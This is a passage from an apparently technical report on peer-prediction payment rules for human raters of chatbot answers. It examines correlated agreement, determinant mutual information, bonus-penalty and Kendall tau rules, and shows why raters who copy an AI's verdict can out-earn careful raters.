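Each bonus question therefore earns 1, 0 or −1. The requester chooses the questions at random after assigning the work, so raters can't treat bonus questions differently. In the running example, careful raters get 1 on the bonus question with probability 0.68 and lose 1 on the penalty questions with probability 0.5, for an expected score of 0.18, as before. Using a single pair of penalty questions each time adds noise. With the $6 multiplier, the typical swing over 100 bonus questions rises from about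 $28 to about $41. Shnayder and colleagues note that averaging over all the available penalty questions reduces this noise without changing the expected payment.

Careless answers earn nothing because every row and every column of the delta matrix adds up to zero. If a rater's answers are unrelated to what they saw, the payment counts every entry in a column equally, so the positive and negative entries cancel. When both raters are honest, the payment includes all of the positive entries and none of the negative ones. No other pair of strategies can earn more, because each entry counts at most once.

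CA doesn't always give raters a reason to make fine distinctions. If seeing either a monkey or an ape in a photo makes a peer more likely to say "monkey" or "ape", the two answers have identical rows of ones and zeros in the sign table. A rater can then report "ape" for both and earn just as much. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the condition for a strict incentive, which is that no two rows and no two columns of the table are the same.

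The requester needs to know only the signs. A requester who doesn't know them can estimate them from half of the questions, use them to score the other half, and then swap the halves, so that no label affects the table used to score it. When there are two possible answers and raters agree more often than chance, the signs are already known and CA reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The agreement rates of 67–77% in the preference datasets described earlier suggest that this is the case for most requesters.

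### Scores as measures of information

These scores measure how much information one rater's labels provide about another's, a quantity called *mutual information*. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proposed basing raters' pay directly on such a measure and showed that the rules of Miller and colleagues, Prelec, and Dasgupta and Ghosh all fit the same framework.

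There are several ways to measure mutual information. Zhang and colleagues explain that the CA score is the one based on *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of probabilities. In the running example, the four probabilities are 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34 for careful raters, and 0.25 each for unrelated labels. Each gap is 0.09, so the total variation distance is 0.18.

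This reading explains why raters can't raise their scores by tampering with honest labels. Information theorists call such tampering *garbling*, which includes guessing on some questions, reversing some judgements, and reporting A whenever in doubt. Garbling one variable can never increase its mutual information with another, a result called the *data processing inequality*. A garbled label depends only on the careful signal and some randomness that is unrelated to the peer's labels, so it can't reveal more about those labels than the careful signal did.

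With two possible answers, A and B, let x be the probability that a rater reports A after judging A to be better, and y the probability that they report A after judging B to be better. Against a careful peer in the running example, the rater's average CA score is 0.18 × (x − y). An honest rater has x = 1 and y = 0 and averages 0.18. A rater who reads half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest has x = 0.75 and y = 0.25 and averages 0.09. A rater who answers without reading has x = y and averages 0. Since x − y can't exceed 1, no rater can average more than an honest one.

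The argument covers only labels that a rater makes from their own careful signal and private randomness. A rater who also uses something that peers may be reporting, such as an AI's verdict, is not garbling that signal.

### How few questions are enough?

CA requires knowing which answers tend to occur together. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduces a measure, *determinant mutual information*, that does not. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product of the entries on the other. It is zero when the two raters' labels are unrelated. For careful raters in the running example, it is 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09.

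To calculate a payment, the requester splits the shared questions into two groups and, for each group, makes a table of how often the two raters gave each pair of answers (AA, AB, BA or BB). The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. In Kong's illustration, two raters with opposite tastes answer 11 questions. The determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. The rule pays raters who reliably disagree as well as those who reliably agree, because one rater's answers are equally informative about the other's in both cases. The requester doesn't need to know which kind of raters they are.

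The two groups must be separate because counts from a few questions are noisy. Squaring a single determinant would pay a random answerer a positive amount on average, since squares are never negative. Multiplying two independent determinants lets the positive and negative errors cancel, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased* because its average equals the quantity it estimates.

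Kong's rule needs at least twice as many shared questions as there are possible answers, so preference labels, which have two possible answers, need four. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, proved that four is the minimum when there are two answers. They considered measures that are zero for unrelated labels, that garbling can never raise, and that a requester can estimate without bias from a fixed number of shared questions. With three or fewer questions, the only such measure is zero for everyone. With four or five, the only others are the squared determinant and its multiples. With six, there are more.

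The probability of any set of labels on k shared questions is a product of k entries from the table of probabilities. Any average payment is a sum of such products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most k. The average payment must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, which makes the determinant a factor. But the determinant changes sign when raters go from agreeing to disagreeing, and the average payment must never be negative, so the determinant has to be squared. The squared determinant has degree four, so the payment rule needs at least four shared questions. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, contains logarithms, so no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

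CA and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule need fewer questions because they assume more. With two answers, their average score is twice the determinant (2 × 0.09 = 0.18), which has degree two. This score is negative for raters who disagree more often than chance, and those raters could gain by reversing their labels, so a requester who uses it must assume that careful raters tend to agree. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extended the results to longer lists of answers. If both raters choose from n answers, 2n shared questions are necessary and sufficient. If one rater uses a five-star scale and the other says only yes or no, every rule of this kind must pay the first rater zero on average.

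Four questions are enough to get the average right, but they provide very little information about an individual rater. In the running example, two careful raters who share four pairs get a payment of zero about 92% of the time, because the payment is nonzero only if both raters use both answers in each group of two. Aznag and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over the possible ways to divide the questions, and show that no unbiased estimate of the measure is less noisy with the same number of questions.

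The determinant rule also penalizes partial effort more heavily. A rater who guesses on half the pairs halves the determinant, and so earns a quarter of the full-effort payment for half the work. The rule doesn't need to assume that careful raters agree more often than chance, but that assumption is already fairly safe for preference labels, where careful raters are known to do so. Zhang and colleagues build on CA instead because it is simple and has performed well in practice, while the alternatives are often complicated or noisy.

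### What the rules guarantee

Four different promises appear in this literature. Each concerns average payments.

- **Truthful equilibrium:** if everyone else works and reports honestly, no rater gains by doing otherwise. Paying everyone the same amount meets this condition when effort is free, so authors usually ask for a strict version in which deviating costs money.
- **Best equilibrium:** no other equilibrium pays raters more than the honest one.
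- **Informed truthfulness:** no combination of strategies pays more than universal honesty, and any combination in which somebody's answers ignore what they saw pays strictly less.
- **Dominant truthfulness:** honesty pays at least as well as anything else whatever the other raters do, and strictly better than any garbling that loses information if at least one suitable peer is honest.

| Rule | What it needs beyond the labels | Promise |
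|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | A peer's likeliest judgement is always the rater's own | Truthful equilibrium, but blind agreement can pay more |
| Miller and colleagues | The probabilities behind raters' judgements | Strict truthful equilibrium, but blind agreement can pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | Raters' predictions, and very many raters per question | Best equilibrium |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two answers, and careful raters who tend to agree | Best equilibrium |
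| Correlated agreement | Which answers tend to occur together | Informed truthfulness |
| Determinant rule | Shared questions numbering twice the possible answers | Informed and dominant truthfulness |

Shnayder and colleagues argue that informed truthfulness is what matters in practice, because it removes the incentive to skip the work. Raters who have already formed an opinion have little reason to misreport it if misreporting doesn't pay more. All of the many-question rules in the table allow one exception, in which every rater reverses every label, reporting B for A and A for B, and they all earn as much as honest raters. This takes full effort and perfect coordination, so it isn't much of a threat.

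Even dominant truthfulness guarantees less when judgements take effort. Kong's 2019 proof applies to people who already have an opinion, such as diners who have eaten at a restaurant. She notes that the definition has to change when forming an opinion takes effort, because no rule of this kind can make effort worthwhile for a rater whose peers make no effort.

### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs assume that raters care only about their average pay and don't coordinate their answers. They don't cover a contractor who picks the worse answer to sabotage the training, like the one who spoke to Cox. The proofs also make four assumptions about the labels.

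**Errors are independent given the truth.** This holds for careful raters in the running example, and Miller and colleagues assume it. CA and the determinant rule don't need it to reward honesty, because they depend only on how raters' labels relate to each other. Kong does need it to show that, with at least three informative raters, the better ones get higher determinant scores on average. Without independence, a score also rewards shared mistakes. When each rater defers to the same AI verdict on half the pairs, as in the earlier example of over-trust, the CA score rises from 0.18 to 0.245 while accuracy falls.

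**Each rater uses one strategy across all questions.** The strategy may be a mixture, such as working on 70% of pairs and guessing on the rest, but it can't choose one label based on another. Under CA, raters gain nothing by varying their strategy from question to question, provided each rater sees the questions in a random order. The determinant rule multiplies results from different questions, so the same argument doesn't apply. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines raters who look at all their questions before choosing any labels, for example to keep the numbers of A's and B's equal. Honesty is still an equilibrium for such raters, but informed and dominant truthfulness both fail, even when there are only two possible answers.

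**Each rater has one signal.** In the standard model, a rater either does the work and sees the careful signal or sees nothing useful. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks also offer low-effort signals, and that the models of the time assumed these didn't exist. AI assistance makes low-effort signals much harder to ignore.

**The questions are similar.** Raters must have no way to tell one question from another before reading it, and each combination of labels must be as likely on one question as on any other. The deduction for agreement across different questions makes sense only if those questions are comparable. This is plausible when raters sort photographs into cats and dogs. It is less plausible for preference pairs, because a tax question may come right before a request for a poem, and the letter A refers to a different answer each time.

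## Do these rules fit judgements about which answer is better?

These rules assume that questions are drawn independently from the same pool and that raters share the same tastes. Preference labels often violate both assumptions. A rater who likes short answers when most people like long ones can read carefully and still disagree with most other raters. And when raters compare several answers to the same prompt, the comparisons are related. If most people prefer answer a to b and b to c, they probably prefer a to c.

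### Honest raters with unusual tastes

Suppose a careful rater in the running example has unusual tastes and matches the majority preference on 60% of pairs instead of 80%. This rater agrees with other careful raters on 56% of pairs, for an average correlated agreement (CA) score of 0.06. A rater with ordinary tastes who reads a third of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest also averages 0.06. At $6 a point, both earn 36 cents per pair, but the careful rater does $1 of work on each. The careful rater would earn more by reporting what they think most people would like, which would hide the difference in taste.

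Statistical models of rater quality can lead to the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability number for each rater. If the ordinary careful rater has a reliability of 1, the one with unusual tastes gets about 0.29 and looks like someone who isn't paying much attention.

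Whether this matters depends on what the requester wants the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's contractors to apply its own researchers' preferences, and used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off. For that purpose, an unusual taste is an error. But a developer who wants to know what the public prefers loses information whenever it drops a rater with unusual taste. Filtering can change the results a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, although their filter targeted inconsistency rather than unusual taste.

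*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020, extended from a 2017 conference paper) adapts CA to raters who differ. One of its examples has four raters in two camps of two, who tend to agree within their camp and disagree across camps. If the requester paid for matches and deducted chance agreement, each honest rater would average 0.30 against their ally, and −0.30 and −0.10 against the two opponents. The overall average is −0.03, so all four would lose money by being honest.

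Their rule sorts raters into groups by how they label, then estimates a separate delta matrix for each pair of groups. For two opposed groups, the positive entries are where the raters give different answers, so the rule rewards those combinations. This raises each rater's average in the example to 0.23. Grouping also keeps the amount of data manageable, because three groups need only six matrices, while forty raters treated individually would need 780, one for each pair.

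The guarantee is approximate, in that any other set of strategies can pay at most slightly more than universal honesty. The size of that margin depends on how well the groups fit and how much data the requester has. Answering without looking still earns zero on average. In eight crowdsourcing datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that a few groups were enough to keep the grouping error small.

This solves the problem of opposed tastes, but not of tastes that are only loosely related. The rater who matches the majority on 60% of pairs still agrees with most peers slightly more often than chance. As long as most peers have ordinary tastes, the table of ones and zeros therefore doesn't change and the score stays near 0.06. Agarwal and colleagues expect Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler rule to handle most differences in taste when there are only two possible answers, because raters will still tend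 to agree. Preference raters do tend to agree on average, but a small group may still have opposed tastes.

Grouping also requires many shared questions that look alike in advance, and raters who base their reports only on their own signals. Copiers violate the last condition. In the running example they agree with one another on 95% of pairs, so they would form an unusually tight group, and the requester could not tell from the labels whether its members have similar tastes or copy the same chatbot.

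### When one comparison predicts another

CA treats agreement between two raters on different questions as chance, and deducts it. But suppose that, on the penalty questions, one rater judges whether a is better than b and the other judges whether c is better than b. If b is poor, both will tend to answer yes, so their agreement is not just chance.

Suppose three answers are equally likely to be in any order of quality, and careful raters judge each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their answers to these two questions match 56% of the time rather than 50%, so the score for careful work falls from 0.18 to 0.12. If the second question instead asks whether c is better than a, their answers match only 44% of the time and the score is 0.24.

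A requester with thousands of prompts can take the two penalty questions from different prompts. Shuffling the order of the answers also makes the errors cancel on average. The problem is harder to avoid when there are only a few items and raters compare all of them. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, had already extended CA to questions with different distributions of answers, such as questions about different places in a city. Links between comparisons are a separate difficulty, but they also let a requester score a label using labels on other pairs.

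### Paying for labels that fit into one ranking

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, built a payment rule on these links. It needs three answers to the same prompt and three raters, each of whom compares one pair:

1. The rater to be paid compares a with b.
2. One peer compares c with b.
3. Another peer compares c with a.

Write s<sub>ab</sub> = 1 if the rater prefers a to b and −1 if they prefer b to a, and likewise for the other pairs. The rater receives the *bonus-penalty payment*:

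$$\text{payment} = s_{ab}\,s_{cb} - s_{ab}\,s_{ca}$$

The rater gains 2 by matching the first peer's label but not the second's, loses 2 in the opposite case, and otherwise gets 0. This favours honesty because a rater who prefers a to b has evidence that a is good and b is poor. The third answer, c, is then more likely to beat b than to beat a, so the first peer is more likely than the second to report a 1.

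The argument relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If people usually prefer x to y, and usually prefer y to z, then they must prefer x to z by a larger margin than either:

$$P(x \succ z) > \max\{P(x \succ y),\ P(y \succ z)\}$$

The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition. If x's reward is 1 higher than y's, and y's is 1 higher than z's, the model gives a 73% chance that x is preferred to y, the same chance that y is preferred to z, and an 88% chance that x is preferred to z.

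It isn't enough for people to prefer x to z more often than not. In a counterexample from Chen, Feng and Yu, raters choose the better answer 90% of the time when comparing neighbours in the ranking, but only 60% of the time when comparing the best with the worst. An honest rater would then average about −0.21. Something like this could happen with chatbot answers if neighbours are near-copies, so that one flaw determines which is better, while the best and worst differ in too many ways to compare easily.

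Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if the condition holds and there are at least three answers and three raters. It also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one where everyone reverses every label, which pays the same. If the peers ignore what they see, their two labels have the same distribution and the bonus and penalty cancel, so the average payment is zero. The theorem does not cover equilibria in which raters use different strategies, and the model leaves out the cost of effort.

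The payment is −2 when the three labels form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Otherwise the labels are transitive, meaning they fit into a ranking, and the payment is 2 if c comes in the middle and 0 if it comes first or last. Chen, Feng and Yu show that when the peers are honest, the label with the highest average payment is also the one most likely to make all three transitive.

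### Sushi and pop music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on an existing dataset in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaging over 100 random sets of three sushi and two peers. Their main sample was 249 women aged 30 to 49 from the same part of Japan, chosen to limit differences in taste. About 76% of them would have received a positive payment, with an average of 0.137. When the researchers replaced everyone's labels with coin flips, that share fell to about half.

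The results hardly changed with all 5,000 people in the dataset: 78.5% had positive payments, and the average payment was 0.138. In the smaller groups tested, the average ranged from 0.105 to 0.175. The rule worked even though only 69% of sets of three sushi in the main sample satisfied strong transitivity, while all of them satisfied ordinary transitivity.

More than a fifth of the 5,000 would have earned nothing or lost money for an honest ranking. With 100 trials each, about one person in six would get this result by chance alone, so unusual tastes probably explain only a small part of it. A requester could not tell from one low payment whether bad luck or unusual tastes had caused it.

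A second test, on the music site Last.fm, used a different version of the rule, which pays people for agreeing more with a friend than with a stranger. The label was whether a user listened to a given artist. Among 1,892 users, honest labels about Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 on average, with 76% of payments positive, while random labels would have earned about zero. For the Beatles, the average for honest labels was only 0.137. These results support the general idea of comparing a likely match with a less likely one, but they aren't evidence about preference labels. A requester also seldom knows which of its raters are friends.

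The proof for comparisons assumes that it makes no difference which rater gets which pair. Chen, Feng and Yu consider this assumption reasonable for the quality of chatbot answers but not for polarised questions. In their example, a buyer who likes new technology may gain by misreporting because the buyer's pay depends on two peers who prefer what is cheap and reliable.

### What the rule pays copiers

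Neither test included raters who all copy the same source. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, works out what they would earn. Suppose every rater copies one fixed AI ranking of the three answers, and the ranking is equally likely to be any of the six possible orders. It need not have anything to do with quality. The labels can never form a cycle, so the payment is 2 when c is in the middle and 0 otherwise:

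$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Now suppose that this ranking is the true order of quality and that careful raters report its comparisons with independent 20% errors. Each label equals the true one with probability 0.8 and its opposite with probability 0.2, so on average it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true label. Each term in the payment multiplies two labels from different raters, which shrinks it by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36:

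$$0.36 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.24$$

The copiers earn almost three times as much as the careful raters. Having each copier query the AI separately does little to fix this. If the AI gives the same verdict on 95% of repeated queries, as in the running example, and the variation is random, copiers still average 0.60. Raters don't need an AI to exploit the rule, because always picking the longer answer also produces labels that fit perfectly into a ranking.

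Copying is also an equilibrium. If the AI's ranking is unrelated to quality and everyone else copies it, a rater who reads the answers scores zero on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that raters' labels depend only on their own judgements and private randomness.

### Paying for agreement on a whole ranking

Chen, Feng and Yu later designed a second rule with Grant Schoenebeck of the University of Michigan. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule, under which raters rank several answers and are paid for agreement on every pair. The score against one peer is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders (the *Kendall tau distance*). With four answers there are six pairs, so two raters who disagree on one pair each score 5 − 1 = 4.

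This applies output agreement to pairs. If neither answer in a pair is favoured in advance, a rater who prefers one should expect a peer to prefer it too, so output agreement no longer has the weakness it had in the safety example.

The formal condition is *stochastic order consistency*. If answer *a* is truly better than answer *b*, any set of impressions in which a rater sees *a* as better must be at least as likely as the same set with the impressions of *a* and *b* swapped. For example, a rater must be at least as likely to score *a* 8 and *b* 5 as to score *a* 5 and *b* 8, whatever they think of the other answers. Some raters' impressions may be noisier than others', but all raters must lean towards the same underlying order, so the condition allows differences in skill but not opposed tastes.

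In return, the rule gives a stronger guarantee than those based on average pay. If a rater's peers are honest, an honest ranking gives the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any false ranking would. This property, *stochastic dominance*, means the guarantee holds for raters who dislike risk and for those who only need to stay above a minimum score to keep their job. When raters rank different subsets of the answers, the rule keeps this guarantee by comparing each rater with one random peer, rather than adding up comparisons with several peers of unequal reliability.

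The rule also allows for raters who know more than they report. A preference rater may think A is slightly better or far better, but can submit only a letter. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies CA when raters see a number on a continuous scale and must choose cut-offs between the available reports. Their choice of cut-offs then affects which reports tend to occur together. The Kendall tau rule avoids this because it needs only the order of the rater's impressions.

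Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters who each ranked 30 items, and honest rankings earned more than random ones across the whole range of payments. On the sushi data, honest rankings did better overall but not at every payment level. When they scrambled one person's sushi ranking with more and more random swaps, that person's average payment fell steadily. In simulations with many items, the score also responded more clearly to a rater's noise, relative to luck, than any rule they compared it with, including the determinant rule and a version of the bonus-penalty rule.

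These experiments tested a single rater who submits a fixed ranking while the others are honest, but not a whole group that submits the same fixed ranking. Such a group gets the maximum score of 1 per pair. Careful raters who each err on 20% of pairs agree on 68% and disagree on 32%, so they average 0.36.

Chen and colleagues propose shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each rater, so that raters can't coordinate by agreeing to put "the first answer" on top. They prove that honest ranking then pays best among strategies that distinguish answers only by the rater's impressions of them, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings. Shuffling does not stop copiers, since an AI can recognise the same answer in any position. Rephrasing might change some of the AI's verdicts, but it also changes what people are judging. Chen and colleagues say the rule would work less well where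 raters can use "cheap signals", which their assumptions exclude. Their example is reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions, and an AI's verdict is another such signal.

### What ordinary preference data can support

Many preference datasets have two answers per prompt and one label per pair. Each rule needs something more.

| Rule | Answers per prompt | Raters | Tastes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
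| CA with groups | Two | At least two on each scored pair, with many shared pairs | A few groups, which may be opposed |
| Bonus-penalty | At least three | One per pair, but different raters on three linked pairs | One shared order |
| Kendall tau | Two or more | At least two on each scored pair | One shared order, with unequal reliability |

The bonus-penalty rule suits requesters who want only one label per pair, but it needs at least three answers to each prompt. Adding a third answer turns one comparison into three, so the same budget covers fewer prompts, though the extra labels are still useful for training. Different people also have to label the linked pairs. A ranking by a single contractor, as in InstructGPT, doesn't qualify because it is transitive by construction.

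The Kendall tau rule would suit InstructGPT's format well if a second contractor ranked the same answers. With two answers per prompt, there is only one pair to compare, and the rule gives a score of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. This is the same as output agreement with the answers shuffled separately for each rater. Careful raters in the running example average 0.36, exactly twice their CA score, so on average the rule separates them from random raters no better than CA does. However, it doesn't need CA's penalty questions, so it avoids the noise they add. A shared pool of 10–20% of each rater's questions, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, would be enough to apply the rule to a sample of the work.

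## Why do the guarantees fail when raters can all consult an AI?

Correlated agreement (CA) guarantees that no strategy pays raters more than universal honest work, but only if each rater has a single signal to report. Gao and colleagues proved in 2016 that when raters can also report something that takes less effort, no rule that uses only their labels can guarantee this in every case. An AI's verdict fits their argument even better than the length of a student's essay does, because every rater can get nearly the same verdict within seconds.

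### A costly signal and a free one

In their model, each rater chooses whether to look at the careful signal about an item or a free, low-effort one, called the *cheap signal*, and then chooses what to report.

The results cover *universal* rules, which a requester can run with three or more raters and without knowing how often careful raters give each combination of labels. CA is universal, but Miller and colleagues' original rule isn't, because the requester has to supply those probabilities. A rule can *elicit* a signal if reporting that signal honestly is an equilibrium. In a *multi-signal environment*, raters have at least two signals that the rule can elicit.

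An equilibrium is *Pareto dominant* if it leaves every rater at least as well off as any other equilibrium would. It is *Pareto dominated* if some other equilibrium makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The two theorems are:

- For every universal rule, there is a multi-signal environment in which the honest equilibrium is not Pareto dominant.
- If the careful signal costs effort and the cheap one doesn't, then for every universal rule there is an environment in which the honest equilibrium is Pareto dominated.

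The proof of the first theorem has two cases. In the first, the rule can elicit two signals, F and G, where F pays every rater at least as much as G and pays at least one rater more. If G is the careful signal in some job and F is the low-effort one, F still pays more because payments depend only on the labels, so honest work is not the best-paid equilibrium. In the second case, no two signals are related in this way, so the honest equilibrium can't pay better than the low-effort one either.

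The second theorem needs only one case, where the low-effort signal has exactly the same statistical pattern as the careful one. Raters earn the same pay for reporting either signal, but the careful one takes more effort, so everyone is better off reporting the low-effort signal.

The running example can produce such a pair of signals. Suppose every rater copies the same AI but reverses its verdict on a random 18% of pairs. Each label then matches the AI's usual verdict about 80% of the time, and the misses are independent if the variation between queries is random. Careful labels also match the majority preference 80% of the time, with independent misses. The two sets of labels look the same, so any rule that uses only labels must pay both groups the same. Even knowing that careful raters agree on 68% of pairs wouldn't help, because these copiers do too.

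The theorems show that each rule fails in some environment, not that it fails in every one. CA could still pay careful raters more if raters seldom agreed on any of the low-effort signals available. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2020 summary of a later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describes a low-effort signal that is partly informative about quality and more consistent between raters than the careful one. In the running example, an AI's verdict has both properties.

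The proof that Shnayder and colleagues gave for CA still holds here. If all raters look only at the AI's verdict, that verdict is their signal, and the proof shows that they can't earn more by misreporting it than by reporting it faithfully.

### What copying pays

Two raters who copy the same AI agree on 95% of shared pairs and would agree on 50% of unrelated ones, so each averages 0.45 under CA. Two careful raters average 0.18. A careful rater and a copier agree on 65% of pairs, because both match the majority preference on 60% (0.8 × 0.75) and both miss it on 5% (0.2 × 0.25). Each therefore averages 0.15.

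| What a rater does | Average score if all peers are careful | Average score if all peers copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Copies the AI | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Answers at random | 0 | 0 |

If everyone else copies, a rater who starts reading does $1 of work per pair and cuts their score from 0.45 to 0.15. Universal copying is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays two and a half times as much as universal honesty. Even a rater who could read the answers without effort would earn more by submitting the AI's verdict. A lone careful rater scores less than the copiers as long as two copiers agree on more than 65% of pairs, so the copiers don't need to agree on 95%.

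Honest work can still be an equilibrium, but sustaining it costs much more. Careful work gains only 0.03 per pair over copying, compared with 0.18 over guessing, so the multiplier has to be six times as large, about $33.33 instead of $5.56. At the $6 multiplier used earlier, a rater whose peers all work carefully keeps 8 cents per pair by also working carefully, after the cost of effort, but 90 cents by copying.

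With a $34 multiplier, careful work pays slightly better than copying as long as everyone else works carefully. A careful rater earns $6.12 per pair, or $5.12 after subtracting the cost of effort, while a lone copier earns $5.10. Raters would have trouble noticing this difference because, over 100 shared pairs, careful work raises expected pay by $102 for $100 of effort, while luck typically moves a careful rater's pay by about $159 up or down. The higher multiplier also raises the pay from universal copying, with each copier now earning $15.30 per pair for almost no work.

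A few copiers are enough to upset the honest equilibrium. If a share f of a rater's peers copy, the average scores are

$$\text{careful: } 0.18 - 0.03f \qquad\qquad \text{copier: } 0.15 + 0.30f$$

The two are equal when f is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that share, copying scores higher even before counting the effort it saves, so no multiplier can make careful work pay. Below it, the requester can still pay enough, but the multiplier needed rises quickly as f approaches 1/11. With a multiplier of about $67, careful work pays only if fewer than one peer in 22 copies.

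The lower of the two rates of AI use in Xu and Malkin's survey, 8% on Prolific, is still above one in 22 (about 4.5%), though preference raters may copy more or less than that.

### Collusion without communication

Raters had signals that took little effort to read long before chatbots. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* notes that raters could base their labels on an irrelevant detail, such as the first word of an essay, and still get the best possible pay from rules that use many questions. It calls such behaviour "impossible to fully rule out". In the running example, raters could choose A whenever the prompt begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If the requester shuffled the answers the same way for everyone, and about half the prompts began with such a letter, these raters would agree on every pair and score 0.5 each.

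This scheme requires the raters to find each other, agree on a code and trust one another to follow it. A rater who tries it alone among careful raters scores zero. Leaving effort aside, raters score higher by following the code than by working carefully only if more than about 26% of their peers follow it too. A requester can make such an agreement harder by hiding raters' identities, matching them at random and shuffling the answers separately for each rater.

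Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede in a footnote to the 2020 summary that students in a large class would be unlikely to agree on which superficial feature of an essay to use. They add that students who combine several such features could still arrive at similar grades. An AI does this for raters by combining everything it picks up from the two answers into one letter, and it gives nearly the same letter to everyone who asks.

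Copiers therefore don't need to communicate, or even know that other raters copy. The first rater to copy already scores 0.15, and the score rises as others independently do the same. Each may copy just to finish sooner, without aiming for the extra agreement. Hiding raters' identities doesn't prevent this, and a warning against collusion won't seem to apply to someone who has never spoken to another rater.

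Game theorists call a set of strategies built on a shared signal a *correlated equilibrium*. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of coordination between language models, explains that such a signal can give players higher joint payoffs than randomising independently would. Traffic lights are the usual example, because drivers who have never met can use them to avoid a crash. For copiers, the shared signal is the AI's verdict, and they agree from the first pair. Players in a laboratory game also coordinated on false reports, but they had many rounds to learn how, according to Lehmann's survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).

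Honest raters also agree without communicating, because one answer is better or because they have similar tastes. A requester who sees agreement above the 68% expected of careful raters can't tell from that number whether the raters conspired, copied, deferred to the AI in good faith or got an unusually easy batch. The right response depends on the cause. Raters who conspired may deserve dismissal, while raters who defer too readily need better training or less AI help.

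### Is the truth the obvious choice?

One objection is that raters will settle on the truth anyway, because it is the answer they all expect each other to give. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a *focal point*. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed using focal points to bring facts such as exchange rates onto the Ethereum blockchain. He illustrates the idea with two prisoners who go free only if they pick the same number from a list that includes 14237, 59049 and 100000. Most people pick 100000. His system would pay everyone whose report fell in the middle half of all reports, in the hope that the truth would stand out like the round number. Detectives use the same principle when they question suspects separately, because suspects can match each other's stories more easily by telling the truth than by coordinating on a particular lie.

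Buterin saw that someone could create a second focal point by announcing a false value in advance. He thought a small group would struggle to dislodge the truth but a large one might succeed. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) objects that focal points are an informal idea meant for people who can't communicate, and that such a system pays people for matching the majority even when the majority is untruthful. The Ethereum Foundation's post *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) compares two cases that produce the same reports. In one, the truth is B and 80% of participants honestly report B. In the other, the truth is A and 80% have taken a bribe to report B.

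The objection is strongest for facts like an exchange rate, which anyone can look up in a moment and which looks the same to everyone. For such facts, the signal that takes the least effort to get is the truth itself. With preference labels, a rater needs five minutes to form an opinion, and careful raters disagree on almost a third of pairs. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example of an obvious answer that is wrong. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. The correct answer is Maine, but an expert paid for matching other people would do better to say Florida.

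When all raters can consult an AI, they have access to the same answer for every pair. Suppose a rater wants to predict an unknown peer's choice. If the peer is careful, the rater's own careful judgement is right 68% of the time and the AI's verdict 65%. If the peer copies the AI, the rater's judgement is right 65% of the time and the AI's verdict 95%. Copying the AI therefore predicts a careful peer's choice almost as well as careful judgement does, and predicts a copying peer's choice far better.

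Research suggests that language models can give matching answers without being told to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instruction was only to pick an answer, with no mention of anyone else, the models' answers matched more often than people's did. This lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, where the natural choice often depended on culture. The results show that what stands out to a model can differ from what stands out to people. They don't show how often models agree on preference pairs, because no answer to these questions was better than another.

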